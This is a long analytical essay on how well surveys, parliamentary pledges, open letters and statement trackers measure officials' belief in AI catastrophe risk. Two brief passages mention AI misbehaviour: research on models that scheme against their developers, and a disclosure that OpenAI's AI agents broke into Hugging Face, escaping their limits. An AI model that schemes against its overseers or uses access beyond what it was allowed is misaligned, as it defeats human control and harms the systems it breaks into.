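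The form of the questions may explain part of the gap. Respondents could apparently enter any number from 0 to 100 for loss of control, but for catastrophe they chose from a set of ranges, several of them below 10%. People infer from the options which answers are normal, so a list that starts with "below 1%" could have pushed the catastrophe estimates down, though this is unlikely to account for a gap as large as 87% versus 26%.

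The errors in the Institute for Security and Technology's (IST) publicity all make the result on human control of AI sound stronger or simpler than it was. IST wrote in its press release that 33% of respondents "expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", but 33% was the median probability, not a share of respondents. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the lead author telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within a decade, though half of them had put the chance at 33% or lower. DiMolfetta's (2026) trade press headline, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, was more careful, referring to dozens of officials who saw at least a 10% chance of losing control.

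The word "catastrophe" can be stretched in the same way. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The study set a lower threshold for catastrophe than IST, which asked respondents to imagine at least 10 million deaths, and this helps explain why its result looks far more alarming. In the study, an event could qualify by killing more than a million people, by costing more than $100 billion, as one bad hurricane season can, or by having "civilizational-scale intangible impacts".

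### Misuse came first

When IST asked respondents for the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second at 51%. The option closest to loss of control, humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, tied for third with security flaws in AI systems. Only 39% chose it, even though nearly all respondents saw a real chance of AI operating outside human control.

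The two answers are compatible. The ranking was about national security, and someone who has spent a career watching Russia or China will naturally think first of what those states might do with a new weapon. A person could also regard loss of control as fairly likely but mostly harmless, or as disastrous but further off. Still, the ranking suggests that much of the risk of catastrophe respondents estimated came from what people might do with AI. An advocate who quotes the 26% as evidence that officials fear rogue machines is claiming more than the question supports.

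The ranking also resembles what US agencies publish. Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, went through the intelligence community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment and found no mention of human extinction or superintelligence. He argues that the agencies see AI as magnifying existing threats, and that they are basically right. One passage he quotes does express a mild concern about control, calling it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines". The assessment is a negotiated public document, so it is poor evidence of what the analysts who wrote it would say if asked for a probability.

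### What the 61% counts

IST opened its press release by saying that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above their own tolerance. That majority was 34 of the 56 respondents who gave concrete answers about both the probability of catastrophe and the acceptable limit. Of the 56, 25 (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine (16%) put it in the same range and 22 (39%) put it in a lower one. The 34 make up 61% of those who answered both questions concretely, but only 31% of all 111 respondents.

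In the foreword, IST's chief executive and a retired general refer to "a majority of respondents" without this qualification. A chart title in the appendix makes the stronger claim that most experts placed the risk *above* their threshold, but only 45% of the 56 did.

The 61% also depends on how much risk respondents will accept. Suppose one respondent thinks there is a 2% chance of catastrophe and would accept only a chance below 1%, while another thinks the chance is 15% and would accept 20%. Only the first counts toward the 61%, even though the second thinks a catastrophe is more than seven times as likely. If respondents became less tolerant of risk, the percentage would rise even if their estimates of the danger stayed the same.

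IST also compared ranges rather than exact numbers, so respondents could count as being at their limit when their estimate was well below it. Someone with an estimate of 1.5% and a limit of 4.5%, for example, would have picked the range from 1% to under 5% both times. The effect is largest at the bottom of the scale. "Below 1%" was the most popular limit and seems to have been the lowest range offered, so anyone who chose it would be among the 61% even if they thought the chance of catastrophe was one in a million.

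This could account for most of the result. About 46% of all respondents who named a limit chose the lowest range. If the same share of the 56 did so, about 26 of them would have been at or above their limit whatever they thought of the risk, out of the 34 people in IST's majority. We would need the individual answers to find the real number.

The answers about how much risk is acceptable are more informative on their own. About a quarter of respondents would accept a 5% or greater chance of a catastrophe in exchange for leading the world in AI, and 12% would accept a chance of 20% or more. People with these views can believe the danger is severe and still favour going ahead.

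### How far the sample can stand for officials

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important issue. More than 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Their comments suggest that this is unusual in their field. Almost all agreed that the national security sector underestimates the pace of AI progress, and several described colleagues who were only now starting conversations that specialists had held years before. If they are right, the average official expects less from AI than the average respondent does, and may never have thought about the probability of losing control of AI.

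The team also admits that every respondent saw the answer options in the same order. People tend to favour options near the top of a list, so the threat listed first in the ranking question may have ranked higher as a result. Order matters less for questions where respondents typed in a number.

The report gives much less information about its sponsor, FLI. In October 2025, FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the statement as a sign that different communities are converging on limits for AI, but name FLI as its publisher only in a footnote. FLI's head of AI and national security called the survey results a "wake up call" in the press release. IST says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and nothing suggests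 that FLI altered any numbers. But a sponsor can also affect a survey through the choice of questions and who agrees to answer them. Invitees who dismissed the risk of losing control of AI had less reason to spend 50 minutes on a project that IST had publicly launched with FLI.

IST also had an interest in the subject. Two months before the survey opened, it published *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a study of how to detect a loss of control. Some people in IST's network may have learned about loss of control from IST before being surveyed on its likelihood.

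On the other hand, several results would have disappointed a sponsor looking for support. Most respondents put the probability of extinction below 1%. Only 12% wanted to prioritise safety strongly over speed of development, and 38% chose a balanced approach. Respondents rated international coordination lowest among the ways of preventing a catastrophe. A survey that reached only people alarmed about AI would probably not have produced these answers.

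IST also counts current and former officials together in the 87% and has not published the split. According to Mauro, Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said at the launch event that many respondents were still serving. But the senior people IST's chief executive listed there were former under secretaries, retired generals and former National Security Council directors. Former officials can speak more freely, so their answers are more likely to reflect their private beliefs. But some may have left before the current generation of AI existed, and some may now work for organisations with a stake in the debate. Serving officials have to carry out a Pentagon strategy that puts speed ahead of caution, and those who dislike talk of catastrophe may be the least likely to accept an invitation like IST's.

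IST opened the survey just after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and closed it on 15 July. Six days later, before the results were published, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The lead author said in the press release that she was sure such incidents would have influenced the results. The survey therefore predates the first time AI agents escaped their limits too publicly for officials to ignore, and a repeat today might well give higher figures.

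Non-response adds wide uncertainty. If all 111 respondents answered the question about catastrophe, the 26% who gave it a chance of at least 10% were about 29 people. By the method used above for legislators, the share of all 350 invitees who held that view could be as low as 8%, if none of the 239 who did not complete the survey shared it, or as high as 77%, if all of them did.

Even this range applies only to the 350 people IST invited. IST invited people its staff knew and people those contacts suggested, rather than sampling at random from a list of national security officials. If the whole community numbered 10,000, a modest figure chosen for illustration, the same arithmetic would give a range from 0.3% to 99%. If all 350 had responded, IST would still have learned little about the views of anyone else.

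About 29 experienced people told IST in confidence that they saw at least a one-in-ten chance of AI killing more than 10 million people by 2050. Roughly 14 of the 111 respondents had never served in government, so at least 15 or so of the 29 were current or former officials. Because the sample wasn't random, the survey can't show how common this view is, but the view clearly exists inside the national security establishment and not only among campaigners and AI researchers.

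Unlike the pollsters of legislators, IST asked for numbers, named the outcome and the deadline, separated catastrophe from extinction, and published its rules for cleaning the data. It also reached a group that Williams said her institute had found very difficult to reach in the past. IST has invited other researchers to analyse the answers. They could compare serving officials with former ones, or check how many of the 34 people in the 61% had set the lowest possible limit.

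Journalists have written little about the survey's sampling. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, called the report a "high-quality snapshot" of the fears and expectations behind AI policy. That description is reasonable if limited to the fears of people who already work on AI policy.

### Other surveys of officers and officials

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe their study as "the first unclassified survey of national security practitioners", which leaves open whether a classified one exists. Several other researchers and companies surveyed similar groups in 2025 and 2026, but on other topics.

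The survey closest in subject covered 350 foreign policy experts. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, published the results in July 2026 as *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. More than 70% called a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change in how governments handle AI, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with the technology. These experts were forecasting politics up to 2035. The 70% is not an estimate of danger, because someone can think that only an accident would make governments change course and still think a serious accident is improbable.

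Research on military officers has concentrated on trust. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) varied the features of a hypothetical AI system to see which ones affected how much officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges trusted it for strategic decisions. He collected the answers in October 2023, so they predate most of the systems now in use. An experiment with 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 tested whether people defer too readily to an algorithm when identifying military targets. Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Humans could gradually lose control by deferring to machines, but neither experiment measured whether officers expect this.

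Two companies that sell services to the US government have polled civilian officials about problems the companies are paid to solve. Booz Allen (2026) surveyed more than 100 federal decision-makers in April 2026 about AI's effect on government cybersecurity, and EY (2026) surveyed 200 about adopting AI and the obstacles to it. No survey of officials or officers other than IST's appears to have asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, so IST's figures can't yet be checked against another survey.

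## Parliamentary pledges on superintelligence

Legislators sign ControlAI's statement by name, so colleagues, constituents and party whips can see who signed, whereas the practitioners IST surveyed answered in confidence. Signatures are easy to count, but they don't include probability estimates. How much they reveal about belief depends on how ControlAI collects them and what the statement commits signatories to.

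### From cold email to public list

The campaign has five steps, according to lgonza: cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament and has had about three people working on outreach to UK parliamentarians. García Martínez, who leads that work, first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) explains that this was slow and that she had more success writing to people with no known interest. She kept following up with those who didn't reply and tried to end each meeting by asking which colleagues might also want to meet.

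A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, usually with two ControlAI staff. García Martínez opens by showing the parliamentarian the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and explaining who some of its signatories are. She does this rather than simply assert that AI could cause extinction, because she thinks a campaigner lacks the authority to make that claim convincingly. Her other material includes research on AI models that scheme against their developers, comparisons with safety rules for bridges and medicines, press articles, and a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 79% of the British public supported creating an AI regulator.

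ControlAI then asks the parliamentarian to support its statement, publishes the names of those who agree, and encourages them to speak out. lgonza credits the briefings with 20 public statements on extinction risk. By that count, at least 105 of the 125 supporters had signed without making a public statement of their own.

The last step is parliamentary action, which has included two House of Lords debates in January 2026, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, and a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a supporter, opened one of the debates by asking about plans for an international moratorium. Parallel Parliament (2026) records that he thanked ControlAI for its support.

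### What a signatory agrees to

The UK version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* makes four claims. Someone who signs in good faith believes all four, but each commits them to less than it may seem to.

| Claim | What a signatory must believe | What a signatory need not believe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | They said it | They are right |
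| Specialised AI boosts growth, innovation and public services | Specialised AI is useful | Any particular view of the dangers |
| Superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" | If someone built them, security would suffer | Anyone will build them, or they would kill people |
| The UK should introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" | Such a law would do more good than harm | AI could cause a catastrophe |

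The word "extinction" appears only in the first claim, which is a checkable report of what other people have said. Someone who thinks those people are wrong can still agree that they said it. The third claim is about superintelligence itself, but it is conditional, and "compromise" could cover anything from stolen military secrets to human extinction.

This reading is probably too strict. People don't usually sign an appeal that opens with a warning they consider absurd, so most signatories presumably think the scientists may have a point. But someone could think that while putting the chance of extinction at 1%, or without ever having tried to estimate it.

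Accounts of the campaign often attribute more to the signatories than the statement they signed does. When Lord Goldsmith signed in November 2025, ControlAI (2025) announced that he was "acknowledging the extinction threat posed by AI". The following month, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) quoted ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, describing the supporters as people who "clearly understand the severity of the problem". By July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) described a campaign for the government to formally classify superintelligence as a security threat, although the statement contains no such request.

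The request for regulation could attract support for other reasons. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, so a Labour MP could sign to hold the party to its word and an opposition MP to point out a broken promise. In *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), a supporter argued that a bill aimed only at the most powerful systems could let specialised AI thrive. Baroness Berger, a leading supporter, told Ahmed that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, but also that Britain relied completely on American and Chinese models. For her, success would include "serious and significant investment" in British AI as well as guardrails on superintelligence.

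### How the list grew

Sources disagree about when the campaign began. García Martínez says the first briefings and requests came in September 2024 and systematic briefing began in November. ControlAI also gives November on its page about its UK work, while lgonza gives December. By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians and about one in three had signed, which implies roughly 25 supporters.

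The list reached 85 in early November 2025 and 90 on 11 November, and passed 100 in the week of 11 December. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) puts it above 110 in results to January 2026. lgonza gives 125 for 5 May 2026, and the latest figure, from Ahmed on 30 July, is "more than 125".

The list grew fastest in the second half of 2025, by around ten names a month. Growth fell to about five names a month in early 2026, and few people seem to have joined between May and late July. García Martínez wrote early in 2026 that the message was "spreading faster and faster". The message could have kept spreading even as the list slowed, since the parliamentarians most willing to sign may already have done so. ControlAI had also turned towards a ban by then.

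The list on ControlAI's website has 120 different names, five fewer than lgonza's total. The page may be out of date, or a few supporters may have preferred not to be listed. The names can be sorted by chamber and compared with each chamber's size, counting 800 members for the House of Lords and 60 for the Welsh Parliament (Senedd), which was its size before the May 2026 election.

| Chamber | Names on the list | Members | Share |
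|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 44 | 650 | 6.8% |
| House of Lords | 44 | about 800 | 5.5% |
| Scottish Parliament | 16 | 129 | 12.4% |
| Senedd | 9 | 60 | 15.0% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 | 90 | 7.8% |
| All five | 120 | about 1,729 | 6.9% |

Using lgonza's total of 125 supporters raises the overall share to 7.2%. For Westminster alone, 93 supporters out of about 1,450 members is 6.4%. lgonza gives 8.9% of all parliamentarians without stating how many parliamentarians there are. That percentage implies about 1,404, which would leave only 475 for the Lords if the devolved legislatures were counted. lgonza may have divided all 125 supporters, including the devolved ones, by the membership of the two Westminster houses alone, which gives 8.6% on the figures used here.

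The shares are highest in Scotland and Wales, where signing commits politicians to the least because the statement calls on the UK government, not their own, to legislate. Both elected new parliaments on 7 May 2026, two days after lgonza's count, so some of those 25 signatories may no longer hold office.

### The one-in-two conversion rate

lgonza reports that about 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI went on to sign. The figure leaves out people who signed without a meeting or before it started. If it applies to about 160 people, the approximate number of meetings, some 78 of them signed afterwards. The other 47 supporters must have joined in another way. lgonza attributes five to ten signatures to constituents' emails, and others probably came through colleagues who had already signed.

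The 160 or so who accepted a meeting are about 9% of the UK's parliamentarians. Andrea says that ControlAI started with cold outreach to all of them, but none of its published accounts appears to give the number who declined or never replied. Non-response bias is as likely here as in the surveys, since sceptics have little reason to accept a meeting. If ControlAI did invite everyone, the 78 who signed after a briefing are 4.5% of those invited, and the other 95.5% includes people who never opened the email.

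The signing rate also rose over time. If a third of the first 70 people signed, and 78 of all 160 eventually did, then about 55 of the remaining 90 signed, or roughly 60%. García Martínez may have become more persuasive, and the news about AI was becoming more alarming. But by then supporters were also introducing colleagues to ControlAI, and someone introduced by a friend who has signed is more likely to sign, regardless of their own beliefs. Some people from the early meetings may also have signed months later.

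A campaign group's briefing is one-sided by design, and nobody from the AI industry is present when ControlAI asks for a signature. García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she met in the first months were only somewhat familiar with AI, so many had little knowledge with which to judge what they heard. Several parliamentarians told her that technology firms often lobbied them too. Ministers also hear from the industry, and lgonza counted 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025.

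Parts of the briefing could persuade an MP to sign without changing what the MP believes about the danger. An MP learns from the YouGov poll that voters like the idea of regulation, which raises the expected gain from signing (*g* in the model above). The scientists' names lower the expected cost (*c*), because an MP who faces ridicule can point to a Nobel laureate. The names may also change the MP's private belief (*b*), which is reasonable, since most people rely on experts for their views on technical subjects. ControlAI has not published before-and-after measures of belief for its briefings like those Kestin and Soares collected from their audience.

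Without such a measure, the conversion rate can't show how strongly a signature indicates belief. Suppose half of the people briefed leave thinking that an AI catastrophe is a serious possibility. If 70% of them sign, then 27% of the others must sign to produce the reported rate of 48.5%, and the likelihood ratio is about 2.6. If only 55% of them sign, then 42% of the others must sign, and the ratio falls to 1.3, which would make a signature very weak evidence of belief.

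The views of the roughly 82 people who heard the briefing and did not sign are even harder to infer. Rejecting any one of the statement's claims is enough reason to decline, so a free-market Conservative who fears extinction but distrusts regulators would not sign. Someone who wants a complete ban might think the statement too weak. Collective responsibility would stop most ministers from signing, and some politicians refuse on principle to sign anything a campaign group sends them. Others may have meant to reply and forgotten. ControlAI does not appear to have published the reasons people gave.

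### Speed compared with other campaigns

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds its recruitment of parliamentarians among the fastest, at about 94 a year.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | Signed a statement |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | about 5.5 years | Backed a climate and nature bill |
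| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | about 12 months | Backed a referendum on EU membership |
| Conservative Environment Network | more than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Joined a group with broad principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 MPs | about 3 years | Signed open letters |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 councillors | about 2 months | Signed an online pledge |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | about 12 months | Pledged to vote on climate |
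| Results UK | more than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Joined parliamentary groups |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Signed a parliamentary motion |

lgonza and the co-author declare an obvious potential conflict of interest. Some ControlAI staff helped to found Torchbearer Community, the group to which both belong, and ControlAI could comment on their draft before publication. They also conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk. They published the work openly so that others could criticise it.

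The numbers in the table count different kinds of supporters. Two of the campaigns recruited councillors or voters, and a quarter of ControlAI's supporters sit in devolved legislatures, while the People's Pledge and Zero Hour totals consist entirely of members of the Westminster Parliament. ControlAI's Westminster supporters divide almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 35 a year, the same rate as Zero Hour's 192 MPs over five and a half years. ControlAI is well ahead of Zero Hour only when peers and devolved members are included.

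Recruitment speed is ambiguous evidence of belief. A campaign can grow quickly because its case is convincing or because its request is easy to grant. The Big Ask won the support of 412 MPs for a motion that lgonza calls a low-commitment action. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as a high commitment, but that is the judgement of people close to the campaign, and an MP might reasonably think a call for the government to keep its promise is fairly safe to sign.

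### What it costs to sign

The best argument for treating signatures as a sign of belief is that signing can make a politician look foolish and brings little reward. A statement that mentions human extinction in its first sentence invites mockery, and few people vote on the issue. An MP who regarded the danger as fantasy could decline to sign, as about half of those briefed in effect did.

Some supporters have also gone well beyond the text. Browne called superintelligence "a threat analogous in scale to that of nuclear war". He spent much of his career trying to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons, so he is unlikely to make that comparison lightly. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt called for Britain to lead a pause in developing the most advanced models. Politeness towards a visiting campaigner is unlikely to explain either article.

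Even a forceful speech may not include the politician's own estimate of the risk. Westminster Brief's *AI Systems Risks* reproduces a Lords debate in which one peer said that the head of Anthropic put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. The peer called creating something more intelligent than humans "obviously extremely serious" but gave no figure of their own.

The other main argument for taking the signatures seriously is that the supporters come from several parties. They include the Conservative former AI minister Viscount Camrose, the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell, Green and Scottish National Party (SNP) politicians, and two bishops. People with such different politics are unlikely to have signed for the same partisan reason.

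But support is spread very unevenly across parties, at least in the Commons. Of the 44 MPs on ControlAI's list, 25 were elected for Labour in 2024, three for the Conservatives and one for the Liberal Democrats. These 29 are about 5% of the 604 MPs elected for those parties. The other 15 are from Plaid Cymru, the Greens, the SNP, the Social Democratic and Labour Party and the Alliance Party, and make up 75% of the 20 MPs elected for those five parties. They include all four Plaid Cymru MPs and all four Greens. None of the five MPs elected for Reform UK in 2024 is on the list.

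Plaid Cymru's MPs are probably not twenty times as worried about superintelligence as the average member of the three largest parties. Members of small parliamentary groups talk to each other constantly, so four signatures from one group may be closer to a single decision than to four independent ones. Members of small opposition parties also risk less by criticising the government because they have no prospect of a job in it.

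The signatories in the Lords are more politically varied, with senior Conservatives, Liberal Democrats and independent crossbenchers among the 44 peers on the list. But peers never face an election, so they too risk less by signing. In both houses the earliest signatures are the best evidence of belief because they carried the most risk, but ControlAI's page does not give the dates.

### The letter to Andy Burnham

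The September 2026 letter urging the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence is a harder test of legislators' beliefs than the statement. More than 70 MPs and peers from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats, the SNP and other parties signed it, including 15 former ministers. Stan reports that they asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill, which would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement.

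A person who backs a ban has to think superintelligence is bad enough to justify giving up its possible benefits. People who only want orderly regulation would not normally go that far, so signing this letter is stronger evidence of worry than signing the statement. The ban would also have a visible downside for Britain, because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. For Labour MPs, signing meant publicly pressing their own prime minister to change course.

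A politician could still sign without expecting a catastrophe. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible loses nothing by banning it. A politician can also support a bill knowing that it will almost certainly fail, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. The letter calls superintelligence a threat to national and international security, which, as in the statement, could mean many things.

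The letter is also tied to the earlier campaign. ControlAI published it and, according to Pinsent Masons, drew up the bill. Stan names five signatories besides Sobel. Four of them (McDonnell, Goldsmith, Arlene Foster and Robin Butler) are on ControlAI's earlier list, and the fifth, the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin, is not. Five prominent people are too few to estimate the overlap for the whole letter, but they suggest that many signatories were existing supporters making a stronger commitment. Even if every signatory was an existing supporter, around 20 of the 93 Westminster supporters did not sign. Sobel had introduced his bill only three days before the letter's date, so some of those 20 may have been undecided or away.

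The former ministers and Butler, a former head of the civil service, are especially interesting because they know how governments handle warnings. Like the former officials in IST's survey, they can also speak more freely than those still serving. But Butler left the civil service in 1998, and some of the ministers may have left government before advanced AI was a serious concern there. The letter shows what these people are willing to say now, but it is weak evidence of what serving ministers and officials believe.

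The letter's timing probably helped, since it followed Jacob Coxon's warning and came less than two months after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) mentioned Coxon's warning in its headline, but also turned the request into one for a "kill switch", which is a power to shut systems down and much less than a ban on building them.

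Burnham's government rejected the bill. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems and that countries should unite behind that principle, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This is a public position on loss of control and does not indicate how likely he thinks extinction is.

### Canada and Germany

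In Canada, ControlAI called for a ban from the start. Its Canadian *Campaign Statement* asks the government to negotiate an international agreement prohibiting the development of superintelligence. Like the UK text, it attributes the warning about extinction to scientists and company heads.

The Canadian text makes a stronger request than the British one, but it makes that request easier to accept by defining superintelligence as systems that can "escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Like ControlAI's other definition, this one includes the danger, so a lawmaker can agree to the ban without deciding whether being much cleverer than people would by itself make AI dangerous.

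The campaign's page lists eight Canadian MPs and four senators individually, plus Martin Champoux, who signed "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois". The total exceeds 30 lawmakers only if his entry counts for every Bloc MP. The Bloc won 22 seats in 2025, so its MPs make up most of that total. A party can endorse a statement without each of its members having read it, so Champoux's entry is better evidence of a party position than of some 20 separate beliefs.

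The 12 individual supporters include Conservatives as well as the Liberal former ministers Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson. lgonza says that one ControlAI employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months. If 12 of those 100 signed individually, the rate was about one in eight, compared with nearly one in two in Britain. More may sign later because the Canadian campaign is younger, but one would also expect a lower rate when the request is for a ban.

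The German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists only one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. It also says that "Canada should negotiate" the agreement, evidently because someone copied the Canadian text without changing the country's name. Mieves may have agreed to a correct version in German, so the page doesn't establish exactly what he endorsed.

### Officials on open letters

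lgonza searched the main legislatures of the US, the EU, the UK and Canada and found only one sitting legislator who had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. lgonza acknowledges that the search could have missed someone.

Lieu declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. ControlAI's UK supporters used nearly identical key words but declared only that other people had said this, so they committed themselves to less. Neither statement gives a probability of extinction.

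Several former officials signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, including Susan Rice (US national security adviser), Mike Mullen (chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff), Mary Robinson (president of Ireland) and Steve Bannon (Donald Trump's chief strategist). All had left office, and it is hard to imagine a serving chairman of the Joint Chiefs signing a public call to prohibit a technology in which the Pentagon wants to lead.

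Their signatures show opposition to building superintelligence under present conditions, but their reasons could differ widely. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* quotes the statement's list of concerns, which starts with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" and includes lost freedoms and national security before "even potential human extinction". A nationalist worried about American jobs and a retired admiral worried about losing control of weapons could both sign in good faith without thinking extinction at all likely.

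## Grading lawmakers' public statements

Unlike a pledge, which covers only the politicians a campaign has approached, a statement tracker tries to cover a whole legislature. Its builder collects what each member has said about AI in speeches, interviews, press releases and social media posts, then applies a rubric, the written rules for what earns each grade. A careful builder also checks a sample of the grades against the original sources.

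Language models have made it cheap to grade lawmakers' public statements. In January 2026 Zephaniah Roe published grades for the whole US Congress that would cost about $300 to reproduce. In November Oz Amram launched the AI Risk Record. It seems to show far more concern about catastrophe than Roe's grades do, but the two trackers differ in almost every respect that affects the count.

### Scores by language model

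Roe used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's statements on AI for *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored each member separately on how "AGI-pilled" they were (slang for taking the arrival of AGI seriously), how concerned they were about existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future), and how focused they were on competition with China.

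For existential risk, the scoring instructions described the most concerned politician as "someone who thinks AI is a risk to humanity—not just the US". On the China scale, a member scored 0 for not mentioning China or not thinking it relevant, and 50 for citing relations with China among other motives. To score 100, a member had to treat those relations as "the only motivating factor on their position on AI" and call an AI race a serious concern.

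GPT-4o's answers varied, so Roe averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model gave a 60% probability to a score of 90 and 40% to a score of 30, the member would get 66. Averaging makes the results steadier, but a 66 could come from a moderately worried member or from an ambiguous quotation for which the model gave substantial probability to both high and low scores.

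Claude found no substantial quotes on AI for 151 of the 535 voting members. Of the remaining 384 or so, Roe counted roughly 20 as AGI-pilled, and the post names 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. Roe described ten of the 11 on the Democratic side as at least somewhat "safety-pilled", but only four of the ten Republicans, including one marked "maybe". The other six Republicans were mainly worried about losing a race with China.

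When Roe plotted the existential risk scores against members' ideology, most of the highest scores belonged to Democrats, though Roe said the graph looked mostly like noise. Moderates also appeared less worried than members at either extreme. A reader pointed out that this could be an illusion, because Congress has few moderates. Any small group of members will fall mostly into two clusters, and the gap between them is easier to see where the dots are sparse. Roe agreed that this was possible.

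### Letter grades for the next Congress

The AI Risk Record covers the Congress elected on 3 November 2026. Amram gives each member a letter grade, and an A or a B means the member has made statements "taking catastrophic risk seriously". Amram gave those grades to 42 senators and 120 House members, or 42% of the Senate and 28% of the House. The site separately records members' positions on four safety-related policy topics.

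Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wrote that "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today", earned what Amram calls a strong A. Senator Chuck Schumer, whom Van Hollen was challenging for the Senate Democratic leadership, got a B. Even Van Hollen's sentence does not mention extinction or give a probability, and risks "for all of humanity" could mean job losses.

| | Roe, January 2026 | Amram, November 2026 |
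|---|---|---|
| Members covered | Congress then sitting | Congress taking office in January 2027 |
| Sources | Claude's web searches | Public statements, including posts collected from X |
| Grader | GPT-4o | Claude, then Amram |
| What the headline count measures | Taking AGI seriously | Taking catastrophic risk seriously |
| Form of the grade | Numerical scores | Letters |
| Human checking | Every quotation in the post, many others, and some scores | Nearly all senators, House members less thoroughly |
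| Headline result | About 20 members | 162 members |

### Why 20 and 162 are not a trend

Comparing Amram's figure with Roe's does not show that concern in Congress grew eightfold in ten months, because Roe's 20 or so members include several who want the United States to reach AGI first and had expressed no fear of it. Roe's post does not give the January figure that would best match Amram's, which is the number of members above some level of concern about existential risk.

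The two graders were also looking for different dangers. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, has warned that "bad guys" could use AI to create new pandemics. That is a catastrophic risk, but Roe was looking for a threat to humanity as a whole and called Rounds only "somewhat safety-pilled". Amram's post uses "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" interchangeably. Its title refers to "x-risk", its count refers to catastrophic risk, and Amram later praises the number of senators taking "the existential stakes" seriously.

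Amram also searched X, where politicians speak more freely. Roe did not collect X posts systematically, and later noted that they provide useful extra context. A member who had posted a warning on X but never repeated it in a speech could be missing from Roe's January results and have a good grade from Amram in November.

Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and the change in membership could raise the number of lawmakers with an A or a B without anyone changing their mind. If 40% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans earned one of those grades, a swing of 30 seats to the Democrats would add nine lawmakers to the count. New members may also have little on record except what they said while campaigning.

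Concern may well have risen in 2026, given how much happened. To measure any rise, a researcher would have to apply one rubric to statements from both periods by members who served throughout. Roe published the January quotations and the code, so the researcher could regrade those quotations by Amram's rubric, but would still have to collect any posts on X that Claude missed.

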